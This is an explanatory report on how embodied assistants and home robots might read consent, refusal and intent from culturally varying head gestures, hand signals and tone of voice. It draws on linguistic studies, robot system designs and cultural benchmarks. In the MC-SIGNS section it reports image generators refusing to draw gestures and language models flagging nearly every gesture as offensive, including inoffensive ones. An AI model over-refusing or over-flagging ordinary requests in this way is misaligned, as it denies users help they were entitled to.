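# Inferring user intent from gesture and tone across cultures in embodied assistants

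## What an embodied assistant infers, and from which signals

An embodied assistant is an AI system with a physical body, such as a home or care robot, that senses people and acts near them or on them. Much of its usefulness depends on working out what people want, which they often express without words. For example, a robot clearing a kitchen counter picks up an open carton of milk and asks the owner whether to throw it away. The owner silently moves their head from side to side. In many places that movement means no, but in parts of South Asia a similar one can signal agreement, and anywhere it might be a reaction to the smell of the milk. Unless the robot asks again, it has to guess whether to throw the carton away or put it back on the counter.

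The robot has to infer intent, which is what a person wants to happen, or wants to convey, in a given exchange. Emotions, commands and preferences are all evidence about intent, but a system that treats any one of them as the intent itself will fail when the two differ. The owner may find the milk disgusting and still want to keep it to take back to the shop. A command is a form of words that only partly settles intent. If someone says "get rid of that" and waves at a crowded counter, the robot must still identify the object. A preference holds across occasions, but an owner who always recycles cartons may want this one in the bin because the recycling is full.

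Misreading refusal, consent or distress can have serious consequences. Refusal means declining or stopping something. Consent is free and informed permission for a particular act, which the person can later withdraw. Distress, such as pain or fear, is not strictly an intent, since a person in pain may want nothing from the robot and may even be hiding the pain, but a machine that works close to bodies still has to notice it.

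### Gesture and tone of voice

The usual classification of gestures comes from the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who sorted them in 1969 by their function in communication. *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) recommends it as a starting point for testing AI models. Emblems, such as a thumbs-up, have a conventional meaning and can replace words. Illustrators accompany speech and show what it is about, as when someone points at a carton while saying "that one". Regulators manage the flow of conversation. Adaptors are self-touching movements, such as scratching one's hair, and people seldom mean anything by them.

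These classes describe uses, and one movement can have several. A nod is an emblem when it answers a question, but a regulator when someone else is talking. The second kind of nod is specifically a backchannel, which, like a murmured "mm", shows that the listener is following but doesn't necessarily agree. A robot that explains its plan to a nodding user and then carries it out may have mistaken a backchannel for a yes.

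Emblems are especially likely to differ between cultures. Yadav and colleagues give the example of the ring made with thumb and forefinger, which means "OK" in the United States and is deeply offensive in Turkey or Brazil. They also draw on the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between symbols, which rest on convention, and indices, which are causally linked to what they indicate. Emblems are symbols in this sense, so interpreting one requires knowing which convention applies. A tremor in the voice is closer to an index, because some bodily state produces it, but interpreting it requires identifying that state, which could be fear, cold, illness or old age.

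Prosody, or tone of voice, is the pitch, loudness, rhythm, pauses and voice quality of speech. Pitch is how high or low the voice sounds, and intonation is its rise and fall over a sentence. Rhythm covers speed and the relative length of syllables. Pauses include the gap before an answer as well as those within it. Voice quality is the texture of the sound, which may be breathy, creaky, tense or whispered. In English, "throw it away" is usually a question if the pitch rises at the end and an instruction if it falls, so prosody alone can determine whether the user has given the robot permission or asked for its opinion.

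Most of what researchers know about these signals comes from fields that were not concerned with machines. Ethnographers spend long periods with a community and record what its members do and how they explain it. Conversation analysts transcribe recordings of ordinary talk in fine detail, including overlaps and the length of silences, and study how each speaker responds to what the other just said. Cross-cultural psychologists typically present the same recordings or pictures to people from different places and compare their answers.

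### Culture as a repertoire

Each person has a repertoire, the set of pairings between signals and meanings that they have learned and use. Culture here means the part of that repertoire they share with others, such as people from the same region, generation, family or profession. Yadav and colleagues describe culture more broadly, as the learned behaviours and symbolic systems that shape how people live together, but the narrower definition is more useful for a robot facing one person.

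Nationality is therefore only a rough proxy. Some diners in Japan ask for the bill by crossing their index fingers in an X, but younger people use the gesture less. Scuba divers of any nationality learn that a raised thumb means "go up" and that a ring of thumb and forefinger means "OK", whatever the ring means in their home country. People who have migrated, or who grew up between two communities, may know more than one meaning for the same gesture and choose between them depending on who they are facing. It is hard to work out how a robot might learn one person's gestures, and how much weight it should give group membership in the meantime.

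Tests of AI models mostly don't measure how well they infer intent from gesture. Yadav and colleagues examined 35 recent papers on images and culture, and criticize the datasets for often reducing culture to naming things such as foods, clothing and rituals. In one test question, the model has to name a rice cake. It could do so correctly without being able to interpret what a guest means by sliding the plate away.

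### From camera and microphone to movement

A modality is one channel of input, such as text, audio or video. A basic large language model works on text. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. An audio language model takes recorded speech directly, not only its transcript. "Multimodal" is a looser label for models that combine modalities, so a model described that way may not process tone of voice.

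Most current robots go from sensing to action in roughly the same way. Cameras, microphones and touch or depth sensors collect data about the surroundings. A general model interprets the data in light of an instruction and chooses a skill, such as walking somewhere or grasping an object. A lower-level controller then converts the skill into joint movements while keeping the robot upright.

*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026), from Stanford and Caltech, lets OpenAI's GPT Astra direct a Unitree G1 humanoid robot around a kitchen the robot has not encountered before. The robot first explores, gathering video, depth-camera images, laser scans and a record of its own joint positions, which Astra uses to build a simulated copy of the room. When a request arrives, the model uses the current camera view and this spatial memory to call skills from a small library: navigate, pick, place, open a drawer, and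 pick from a drawer. It receives the result of each skill and can revise its next decision. Many other designs put another learned model between the general model and the controller to translate plans into motor commands. HomeBody omits this step, so the general model's interpretation of a request leads directly to a choice of skill.

In one demonstration, a person says they have forgotten their medicine and asks the robot to fetch it and throw out a bad carton on the way. The medicine is in a drawer, out of view. The system locates the drawer from stored images, hands over the medicine and discards the carton. The system infers where things are, but the person states the request plainly, and success does not depend on their facial expression, gestures or tone of voice.

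The places where gesture and tone drop out are easiest to see in a formal description. *HumanCLAW* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models can act through a humanoid body, defines each decision as

⟨sₜ, cₜ⟩ = H(p, oₜ, hₜ)

Here p is the instruction, oₜ is the current image from the robot's viewpoint, and hₜ is a short text history of decisions and feedback. The model H returns a skill sₜ and a numerical setting for it, cₜ. A separate motion generator turns these into less than a second of movement, and the loop starts again with a new image.

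The model's only inputs are p, o and h, none of which represents sound. A head shake could enter only through o, which is a single still picture. One frame might show the face turned slightly to the left and the next might show it turned to the right, but h keeps decisions and feedback, not earlier pictures, so the model cannot combine the frames into a movement. The design suits its own tasks ("find a sofa and sit on it"), in which nobody responds to the robot. Passing short video clips to the model would preserve the movement, but only if the camera was pointing at the person's face, which may be out of view while the robot inspects the carton in its hand.

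Tone can be lost even earlier, when speech recognition software converts sound into a transcript. "Fine, throw it away" yields the same text whether the speaker is cheerful or exasperated, and whether the answer came at once or after two seconds of silence. An audio language model receives these differences, though it may not use them well. The industry's plans have relied on words. Brett Adcock, the founder of the robot maker Figure, predicted in an interview covered by The Robot Report that speech would be the operating interface for humanoids, with language models interpreting the user's intent and turning requests into commands.

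Some products also filter sound before interpreting it. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch announcement for 1X's home humanoid, describes a feature that recognises when someone is addressing the robot, so that it responds only when appropriate. This is sensible in a household full of talk, but the filter could discard a groan, a sharp breath or a muttered "not that one", because these may not be addressed to anyone.

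In *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure argues that handoffs between separate controllers are slow and brittle, and proposes one learned system, instead of separate skills, that continuously perceives, decides and acts with the whole body. With fewer handoffs, less of a gesture might get lost, but errors would probably be harder to trace. When HomeBody's model calls the "place" skill with the bin as its target, the call leaves a readable record of how the model interpreted the owner's answer.

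### Robots in homes and care in late 2026

Few people yet live with a humanoid. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped worldwide went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, and about 19% to service and guidance, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) gives the same firm's figures for manufacturing (13%) and logistics (5%). That leaves at most about 3% for private homes, unless some home robots were counted in another category. Shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter, and DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to shops, theme parks and public places. In such places a robot meets strangers all day and has little chance to learn how any one person gestures and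 speaks.

Companies developing robots for the home are largely still taking pre-orders or promising future deliveries. 1X began taking orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Deliveries were due to start in 2026, mainly in the United States, and to reach other markets from 2027. In early November 2026, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called the robot "upcoming". *Forget the LG CLOiD* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Weave Robotics is taking pre-orders for an $8,000 household robot. Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus to customers in late 2027, and *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists hands, durability and AI as the obstacles. *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut* (Poultney, 2026) reports that the co-president of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng expects its humanoid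 to be in homes in "one to two years".

People will also help operate the early home robots. According to 1X's order page, *NEO*, the robot arrives with basic autonomy, and a company expert can supervise it remotely at scheduled times for complex tasks it doesn't know. During those sessions, the expert helps interpret the household's gestures over a camera link, but may be used to different gestures. 1X hopes eventually to help elderly and disabled people, but is still refining such uses, according to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*.

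Simpler companion robots have reached care settings sooner. 설 (2026), in *말 알아듣고 몸짓까지…일상 파고드는 로봇, '사회적 지능' 경쟁*, describes South Korean makers competing on "social intelligence". Much of this concerns what the robot expresses. The firm XYZ, for example, has a humanoid that combines gestures, facial expressions and sounds in more than 3,000 ways. Luna K, a companion robot that some welfare institutions use, has a camera and sensors meant to read a person's emotions and surroundings. Even a correct estimate of emotion, however, is not enough to establish what the person wants done.

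### Why a body raises the cost of a misreading

A chatbot that misreads its user produces the wrong text, which the user can ignore or correct. Software agents can do more harm by deleting files or sending messages, but a robot's mistakes can directly affect people and objects. NEO weighs about 30 kg and can lift more than 68 kg, according to Jang and colleagues. Some of its possible errors are easy to undo, such as putting a carton in the bin. Others are permanent, such as pouring milk down the sink or shredding a letter, and an unwanted touch is over before anyone can correct it.

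*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and finds that most concentrate on physical safety. Recent work in that area aims to avoid collisions, build bodies that yield on contact, and cope with faults and falls. These measures limit the damage a robot does by accident, but they do little when a robot misreads a person and then acts exactly as planned, such as by gently lifting someone who did not want to be moved.

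An embodied assistant's mistakes are also harder to correct than a chatbot's. A chatbot user objects in typed words, which the system handles best. Someone who sees a robot taking the wrong carton to the bin is likely to shake their head harder, put up a hand or raise their voice, which are the same kinds of signal the robot has just misread. If it took the first head movement for a yes, it may take the second for a more emphatic yes.

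## Gestures for yes, no and stop

People often answer a robot's yes-or-no question with a head movement. The linguist Jakobson (1972), in *Motor Signs for 'Yes' and 'No'*, described three systems of these movements in Europe. In the most common one, a nod means yes and turning the head from side to side means no. He attributed this system to Germanic peoples, Russians, Poles, Czechs, the French and most other speakers of Romance languages. Greeks in Athens bend the head forward for yes and throw it back for no. Bulgarians also throw it back for no, but turn it from side to side for yes. Jakobson relied on his own observation and older ethnographic reports and gave no counts, so his essay is better evidence that these systems exist than of how many people follow them.

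### The nod, the shake and the upward toss

People shake their heads for no "almost everywhere in the world", according to the University of Stuttgart's *Why do we shake our heads when we want to say "no"?* (2021), which summarises work by the linguist Fabian Bross. Charles Darwin thought the shake began with infants turning away from food, and the nod with leaning forward to take it. In *Why does a nod mean yes*, Cooperrider accepts this explanation for the shake but not for the nod. Children start shaking their heads at about 10 months on average and nodding at about 14, and researchers who compared five blind and five sighted toddlers saw no nodding among the blind ones. Cooperrider argues that the nod means yes only because it contrasts with the shake, and that other communities settled on other contrasts. This fits Darwin's impression that signals for yes vary more around the world than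 signals for no. If that impression is right, a robot in an unfamiliar place should have more trouble recognising a yes than a no.

The upward toss is a backward jerk of the head, which some Arabic-speaking groups accompany with a click of the tongue. Jakobson placed it in Naples and Calabria as well as Athens. A 1979 survey of European gestures by Desmond Morris and colleagues found it in Greece, Turkey and the parts of Italy that Greeks settled in antiquity, according to the linguist Brian Joseph, quoted in Language Log's *Nods* (2018). Joseph adds that the Italian boundary between the toss and the shake coincides with the ancient one between Greek Campania and Etruscan territory, so knowing that someone is Italian is not enough to predict how they gesture no. Where southern Italians use both movements, according to Jakobson, they regard the toss as more modest, a way to avoid a blunt refusal.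 A system that recognizes only the shake would miss this more polite refusal.

A single head toss is easy to confuse with other signals. Among people who nod for yes, throwing the head back with the chin thrust forward usually signals a question. One commenter on the Language Log post describes a Vietnamese spouse who points at things with the chin. Darwin's correspondents reported that people used similar movements to mean yes, lifting the head and chin in New Zealand and jerking the head back with raised eyebrows in the Philippines and Ethiopia. These reports are 150 years old and second-hand, but they are a reason not to treat the toss as a no everywhere.

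Nods and head tosses are harder to tell apart when repeated. For emphasis, people nod several times (forward, back, forward, back) or toss the head several times (back, forward, back, forward). Jakobson pointed out that the two sequences differ only in the first movement, which observers easily miss. A robot whose camera reaches the person's face half a second late would record the same motion in both cases.

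Greeks also signal yes and no with the eyes and eyebrows, which go down for yes and up for no. Jakobson thought the space between eyebrow and cheekbone was the decisive signal, since a raised eyebrow can replace the head toss altogether. Many Inuit instead raise their eyebrows for yes and wrinkle the nose for no. An outsider may mistake the raised eyebrows for surprise and the wrinkled nose for disgust, so a robot offering food could misread a refusal as disgust at the food.

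### Bulgaria, Albania and South Asia

Russian soldiers who fought in Bulgaria in 1877–78 long remembered that the local gestures for yes and no were the reverse of their own. According to Jakobson, the Russians could switch to the Bulgarian system without much effort. The greater difficulty was that the Bulgarians could not tell which system a Russian was using at any given moment.

Modern Bulgarians use both systems among themselves. Gochev (2025), in *The Non-Standard and Standard Head Gestures for Agreement and Disagreement*, describes the local gestures and the internationally common ones as functioning in parallel. His evidence is personal observation and scenes from Bulgarian films, which can show that both exist but not how often a given person uses each. There is even less evidence for Albania. Jakobson mentions parallels among "a few ethnic groups" in the Balkans and the Near East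 without naming them, and another commenter on Language Log adds Albania.

*Nodding in dis/agreement* (Andonova and Taylor, 2012) does not settle the matter either. It took the Bulgarian reversal as given and tested whether it affects thinking. In the experiment, 22 Americans in Boston and 21 Bulgarians in Sofia followed moving coloured dots with their heads, vertically or horizontally, fast or slowly, and then rated how each colour made them feel from 1 to 7. If Bulgarians associate horizontal movement with agreement, they should have felt better about colours they had just followed from side to side. The two countries did not differ in this way by direction, but they did differ by speed, and Andonova and Taylor suggest that slow movement conveys agreement in Bulgaria. However, Bulgarians gave their highest average rating, 4.66, to colours they had followed with fast vertical movements,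 which supposedly mean no. Andonova and Taylor attribute the missing effect of direction to Bulgarians often seeing people nod for yes in foreign media.

People in South Asia also use the side tilt, or "bobble", in which the ears move alternately towards the shoulders while the face points forward. Outsiders can mistake it for a shake, or may take it for doubt or amazement, which is how Jakobson interpreted rocking the head from side to side. Jabeen, Bryhadyr and Wagner (2022) provide some of the few counts in *Yes or no*. They labelled 755 head gestures in 90 minutes of street interviews from Delhi, and separated speakers' gestures from listeners'.

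Bobbles almost never expressed negation. Listeners used 91% of theirs to agree or to show that they were following, and only 2.5% of speakers' bobbles were negative. Ordinary head shakes were more ambiguous. Speakers' shakes expressed negation 63% of the time, while listeners' shakes expressed agreement or attention 71% of the time and negation only 14.5%. If the owner in Delhi shakes their head in reply to a direct question about the carton, they are answering as the speaker, and the shake is probably a no. If they shake it while the robot is still explaining its plan, they may well mean "go on". These figures come from one kind of conversation in one city, however, and travel writers also describe an unenthusiastic bobble as a polite way to decline.

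### Nods and shakes that do not answer a question

Even where a head shake is the standard sign for no, it has many other uses. At least eight of them appear in everyday conversations recorded in southern Italy, central England and the eastern United States. *Linguistic Functions of Head Movements in the Context of Speech* (McClave, 2000) reports side-to-side movements among American English speakers when they express inclusiveness ("everyone") or intensity ("so good"), and when they are unsure or correct themselves. A user who says "clear everything off the table" while shaking their head is probably stressing "everything".

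A nod is an equally unreliable sign of agreement when it serves as a backchannel, a signal that the listener is following. The usual example is Japanese conversation, where listeners give frequent short responses, or *aizuchi*, such as nods, "un" and "hai", often in the middle of the speaker's sentence. "Hai" is the dictionary word for yes, but here it means roughly "I'm with you". Suppose a robot tells a Japanese user that it will collect the letters on the desk, sort them by date and shred those older than a year, and the user nods after each phrase. The robot should finish the explanation, ask whether to shred the letters, and wait for a response to that question rather than treat the earlier nods as agreement.

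Speakers also nod to elicit backchannels, the nods and short sounds that show someone is listening, and McClave found American listeners extremely sensitive to these requests. Speakers of Arabic, Bulgarian and Korean make them too, using whichever movement means yes in their community. A humanoid robot that nods as it talks to seem friendly could therefore prompt listeners to nod back, and then wrongly count those nods as agreement.

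*Tracing heads* (Bauer, 2026) reports that motion tracking of signed and spoken conversation reveals systematic differences between nods of feedback and nods of affirmation, and between shakes that negate and shakes with other functions. Even a nod with a distinct form may not have a simple meaning, however. *The Assertoric Nod* (Wu and Heritage, 2025) identifies one kind of nod in English by its shape and manner, and discusses "non-concordant" uses of it, in which the nod does not match the speaker's answer to a yes-or-no question.

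Gestures can be ambiguous on their own, so it would help to know how they line up with words. *Negation Beyond the Verbal Channel* (Hammerla, Schrottenbacher and Mehler, 2026) analysed 27 survey interviews that German speakers held in virtual reality, wearing headsets that tracked their gaze, face, head, body and hands. The recordings contained 964 negation words. The researchers paired each one with a nearby non-negated word from the same speaker and trained classifiers to tell the two apart from movement alone.

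The best classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.75. This is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen negation higher than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Movements in the half-second before and after the word were the most informative, but even the 2.5 seconds before it gave an AUROC of 0.74. Removing the face data lowered performance by 0.06, while removing the head or hand data changed almost nothing. This doesn't rule out head or hand signals, because other channels may carry overlapping information and much of the finger data was missing. The results suggest that a robot that looks only for head shakes misses useful evidence in the face.

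The result is far from a refusal detector, though. About 80% of the negations were *nicht* ("not"), which appears in many kinds of statements ("I'm not sure", "not far from here"), and the paper's claims explicitly exclude refusal. The test set also had equal numbers of negations and controls, whereas only about one word in 60 in the interviews was a negation. At that rate, a classifier this accurate would raise many false alarms.

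### Hand signals for stop, come and go away

A raised palm is the most likely signal for "stop". Jakobson noted that many peoples in both hemispheres express no by raising open palms towards the other person and moving them back and forth, as if to fend someone off, or from side to side, as if to brush them aside. Harrison's *The Impulse to Gesture* describes negative gestures in which the hands seem to block, wipe away or push imaginary objects. Andonova and Taylor cite work reporting that French speakers have about ten gestures of refusal, including a wagging finger and a palm held out in front.

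These movements resemble pushing something away, so a stranger is more likely to guess their meaning than that of a nod. They can still be confused with other gestures. An open palm thrust at someone is a traditional insult in Greece, and a palm moving from side to side may be a greeting. But stopping is a reasonable response to all three if the robot is already moving.

"Come" and "go away" are harder, since they call for opposite actions. Americans usually beckon with the palm up, curling the fingers or just the index finger. In much of East and South-East Asia, people beckon with the palm down and sweep the fingers towards themselves, which an American may mistake for shooing someone away. Repeated sweeps pose much the same problem as repeated nods, because the hand moves in both directions and the observer has to work out which stroke carries the meaning.

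People can also signal yes or no with their hands instead of the head movements a robot is designed to detect. Jakobson cites a traveller who reported in 1893 that the Ainu, an indigenous people of northern Japan, did not use head movements for yes and no. For yes, they raised both hands to the chest and waved them downwards with the palms up.

### Looking a gesture up in a table

A robot could store this knowledge in a table that lists what each movement means in each country. If someone in Sofia shakes their head, the table returns "yes". This works only if the robot identifies the movement, the movement has a single meaning in that place, the person follows local usage, and they meant the movement for the robot.

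Identification is the easiest of these to solve. *Classifying head movements in video recorded conversations* (2017) describes a 2005 test in which Morency and colleagues' system detected 75% of nods and 84% of shakes in videos of nine people interacting with a robot, with a false positive rate of 5%. Head tracking has improved a great deal since, but a tracker can only sort movements into the categories its designers provide. "Nod" and "shake" are not enough if the robot must also distinguish tilts from shakes, tosses from nods, and feedback from affirmation.

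The Delhi interviews show that the requirement of a single meaning per gesture fails even within one city. A table could add a column for who is speaking, but it would also need one for what they are responding to. If the robot asks "You don't want this?", a nod may mean that the person doesn't want it or that they do, and the more usual meaning varies by language. Designers can avoid that particular problem by having the robot ask only positively worded questions.

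Bulgaria has two local usages, which makes it the clearest counterexample to the idea that people follow local usage. People also adapt to whoever is in front of them, as the Russian soldiers did. A Bulgarian owner who thinks the robot is a foreign product might politely nod for yes, and the table would then return "no".

Some gestures are not addressed to anyone. *Saying and shaking 'No'* (2021) analyses head shakes that respond to a situation rather than to something someone said, and distinguishes those that express a positive attitude from those that express a negative one. Someone may shake their head at a wonderful view, at a broken plate, or because their throat is irritated. The robot can check whether the person was looking at it and whether it had just asked something. Both checks help, but people also look at a robot while thinking about something else.

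These weaknesses compound. If each of the four conditions held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two times out of three. The table would sometimes be right by luck even when a condition failed. It is more defensible as a warning. A robot in Sofia could use it to recognize that treating a head shake as a no is unsafe, even though the table cannot establish what a particular shake means.

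### What MC-SIGNS tested

Large AI models have absorbed something like this table from their training data, and *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) tested one part of it. Its dataset, MC-SIGNS, pairs 25 gestures with 85 countries in 288 combinations. About five people rated each combination on a scale from "not offensive" to "hateful". The raters came from the country's region, though not always from the country itself. A combination counted as offensive if three raters called it at least rude or one called it hateful.

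The researchers first asked whether models could tell that a gesture is offensive in a named country. Image generators passed by refusing to draw it. The researchers then described only a purpose, such as wishing someone luck in Vietnam. People in the United States cross their fingers for luck, but the gesture can deeply offend people in Vietnam. A model made an error if it drew, suggested or approved the US gesture in a country where it offends.

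| Type of model | Offensive gestures it flagged or refused | Inoffensive gestures it accepted | Errors when given only a purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generators | 10.7% (DALL-E 3), 47.7% (Imagen 3) | 93–99% (DALL-E 3), 70% (Imagen 3) | 84.1% (DALL-E 3), 60.5% (Imagen 3) |
| Language models | 63–99% | 1–61% | 19.0–69.0% |
| Vision-language models | 70–87% (three that over-flagged) | 30–42% (the same three) | 12.9–90.5% |

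Several models did well at detecting offensive gestures only because they flagged nearly every gesture. The small language model Gemma 2B flagged 99% of the offensive gestures and accepted only 1% of the inoffensive ones. Describing a scene, such as a man crossing his fingers at a women's gathering, made the vision-language models over-flag even more. But when the prompt gave only a purpose, many models defaulted to US usage. GPT-4o, which over-flagged in the first test, approved the offensive gesture in 82.8% of cases in the second. The low error rates need some caution because the vision-language models answered a yes-or-no question ("Can I use this gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam?"), and a model that always answered no would have made no errors.

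Yerukola and colleagues also compared gestures that offend in the United States with ones that offend elsewhere, and found that models were more accurate for US contexts. The vision version of Llama 3.2, for example, was right 65% of the time for the United States and 48.3% for other countries. This is worrying for a home robot, because a model that defaults to US conventions gives no sign that it is doing so.

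MC-SIGNS measures whether models recognise offence and which gestures they recommend, but not whether they can tell that someone is refusing. None of its 25 gestures is a nod, a head shake or a head toss. It does include the open palm and the beckoning sign, but a model can recognise that the open palm is offensive in Greece without recognising that this user wants the robot to stop. The vision-language models were also given still pictures cropped to the gesture, and the question named the country, whereas a robot has to find the gesture in a moving scene and may have no information about where the person learned it. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, well before the one that directs HomeBody's robot, so their error rates should not be used as estimates for the models that now control robots.

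## Tone of voice

Tone of voice has three main functions. It can express emotion, as when someone says "it's in the bin" angrily. It can indicate the purpose of an utterance, so that "the bin" may be a question, an instruction, or a complaint that nobody has emptied it. It can also show the speaker's attitude to what they are saying or to the listener, such as reluctance, politeness or sarcasm.

Speakers use pitch, loudness and rhythm for several separate purposes, including expressing emotion and signalling intent. Someone can agree reluctantly without feeling any strong emotion, or give clear permission while furious about something else. The Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *Contextualization cues* (2021) gives the example of "I love that idea", which may be sincere or sarcastic depending on how the speaker says it. The anthropological linguist John Gumperz coined the term contextualization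 cues for signals that help listeners work out how to take the words. The conventions for using them vary by cultural background.

### An offer of gravy

Gumperz studied the staff cafeteria of a British airport, which had recently hired its first food servers from India and Pakistan. Customers and supervisors called the new servers "surly and uncooperative", while the servers complained of discrimination, according to *Interactional Sociolinguistics as a resource*. Gumperz recorded the exchanges at the counter and found that when a customer chose a meat course, all the servers offered gravy with the single word "gravy", but the British servers said it with rising pitch and the South Asian servers with falling pitch. The linguist Deborah Tannen explains in KPBS's *Sometimes getting along comes down to how you say* (2014) that people understood the rising version as "Would you like some gravy?"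 and the falling one as "This is gravy, take it or leave it."

In an interview published by WGLT (2013), Tannen says Gumperz played the recordings back to both sides. He discussed with mixed groups how each side was interpreting the other, and didn't try to correct the servers' English.

The customers first misread the servers' intent, hearing an offer as an announcement. An announcement made little sense to someone holding out a plate, so they assumed that the servers were rude. Detecting emotion more accurately would not have helped, because a server can offer gravy calmly with either intonation. The customers did not know the convention that a falling pitch can also mark an offer.

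A robot tuned to British intonation could make the same mistake. If a speaker of South Asian English picks up a carton and says "the bin" with falling pitch, they may be asking whether it goes there, but the robot would take this as an instruction. The cafeteria case shows how such a misreading happens, but not how common it is, because the retellings give no counts. *Interactional Sociolinguistics as a resource* also attributes only part of the complaints to intonation.

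### Recognising emotion in unfamiliar languages

Psychologists have studied emotion in the voice in much more detail. In a typical experiment, actors record nonsense sentences such as "I nestered the flugs" in different emotions, so that the words don't reveal the emotion. Listeners then choose the emotion from a short list. They do much better than chance, even in languages they don't know. *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis* (Zhang and Pell, 2022) describes one such study, in which listeners from Europe, America and Asia identified emotions in German voices 66% of the time.

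People can recognize emotions across cultures, but they do better with their own group, which psychologists call the in-group advantage. *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition* (Cosme, Tavares and colleagues, 2021) reports that Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found both patterns in a meta-analysis of 97 studies of emotion recognition. Zhang and Pell cite a more recent meta-analysis, by Petri Laukka and Elfenbein, as evidence of the same advantage in recognizing emotion from the voice.

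Zhang and Pell's own experiment is a good example. They played 288 short recordings in English, Mandarin and Hindi to 24 Canadians and 23 people from mainland China who had recently moved to Montreal. The recordings expressed anger, fear, happiness or sadness. Pell, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Speak or shout?*, ran a similar test with 25 native speakers of Mandarin and 25 of Arabic, all of whom also spoke English well. Both experiments used a score that penalises listeners for overusing an answer. For anger, it is

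H = (correct "anger" answers ÷ angry recordings) × (correct "anger" answers ÷ all "anger" answers)

so someone who always answers "anger" gets full marks on the first term but a low score overall. The table gives averages across the four emotions, for complete recordings.

| Listeners | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian (Zhang and Pell) | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.40 | – |
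| Chinese (Zhang and Pell) | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.44 | – |
| Chinese (Pell and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.63 | – | 0.41 |
| Arab (Pell and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.56 | – | 0.56 |

In the first experiment, both groups did clearly better in their own language. The gap was especially large for mild happiness, on which Canadians scored 0.56 in English and 0.23 in Mandarin. A robot that interprets voices as those Canadians did would often miss mild happiness in a Mandarin speaker's voice. The low scores for Hindi are partly due to the recordings, since even Hindi speakers had identified the emotions in them only 70% of the time, while Mandarin and English speakers had identified 85% to 90% of the emotions in recordings of their own languages.

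The Arab listeners are an exception to the in-group advantage. They did as well in Mandarin, which none of them knew, as in Arabic. The advantage is therefore a tendency across many studies, and a robot should not lower its confidence by a fixed amount whenever it meets a foreign speaker. Pell and colleagues also cut the recordings short to find out how much listeners needed to hear to recognize an emotion. On average they needed 765 milliseconds of speech in their own language, compared with 417 for wordless sounds such as laughs and screams, and happiness took more than a second. A short reply such as a curt "fine" can therefore end before a listener has heard enough to recognize the emotion.

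The advantage appears to grow with cultural distance. In *Recognition of emotions in German laughter across cultures*, listeners in Poland and the UK were on average 6% more accurate than listeners in India and Hong Kong. But cultural distance is hard to separate from language and schooling. Cosme and colleagues tried to separate them by comparing 32 people in Portugal with 33 in Guinea-Bissau, a former Portuguese colony. All spoke Portuguese, and nearly all had a university education in a biomedical field. They listened to 72 wordless sounds made by Portuguese actors. Both groups did better than chance for every emotion, but the Bissau-Guineans were less accurate for amusement, pleasure, sadness and anger, though not for relief or fear. A shared language evidently didn't eliminate the difference. However, the experiment had no sounds from Guinea-Bissau, so it can't rule out that the Portuguese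 group was better at this kind of task in general.

*The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* describes two main explanations for this advantage. Listeners may try harder with their own group, or each group may learn its own style of expressing emotion. The first explanation would not apply to a robot, because its effort does not depend on the speaker's group. But if styles differ, a model trained mostly on one group's voices will be worse at recognizing emotion in other groups' voices, just as listeners from that group are.

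Zhang and Pell also tested whether culture affects how much feeling people infer behind a voice. Earlier work on faces had found that Japanese observers assumed people with weak expressions were holding back, so Zhang and Pell expected Chinese listeners to infer more feeling than they heard and Canadian listeners to infer less. But both groups judged the speaker's feelings to be at least as strong as the voice suggested. This is some evidence against designing assistants to assume that East Asian users always feel more than they express.

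These experiments probably make the task look easier than it is for a robot. Choosing from a list lets listeners guess by elimination, and acted emotions may be more typical than spontaneous ones, as *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations* acknowledges. The lists also leave out much of what a robot needs to infer. For example, a user who would rather the robot didn't touch the letters may not be angry, afraid, happy or sad.

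### Hearing doubt

Doubt is closer to what a robot needs to detect when it asks for permission. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) studied how people hear doubt. Instead of relying on actors, they randomly changed the pitch, loudness and speed of each part of recorded made-up words. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs and chose which word in each pair sounded more certain. Averaging their choices showed which features they relied on. Slow words with rising pitch and quieter starts to each syllable sounded doubtful, while faster, louder words with falling pitch sounded certain.

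The researchers then applied these patterns to recordings and played the recordings to about 20 speakers each of French, English and Spanish. The English and Spanish speakers had no exposure to French, but all three groups rated the voices the same way, with no in-group advantage. Goupil and colleagues think this is because the pattern comes from mental effort, which slows speech and disrupts the usual fall in pitch and loudness as the speaker runs out of breath. If so, a robot might not have to learn to recognize hesitation separately for each community.

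That is encouraging, but it has been shown only under narrow conditions. English, French and Spanish are related languages. Another 12 listeners, including speakers of Japanese and Mandarin, gave similar ratings, but the group was too small to tell us much about languages that use pitch to distinguish words, or those in which ordinary statements often rise in pitch. An earlier study with real sentences in Japanese, French and English found an in-group advantage for a mixture of doubt and disbelief. Because software produced the patterns, there was no speaker's state of mind to check the ratings against, so the experiment measured only whether listeners agreed with one another.

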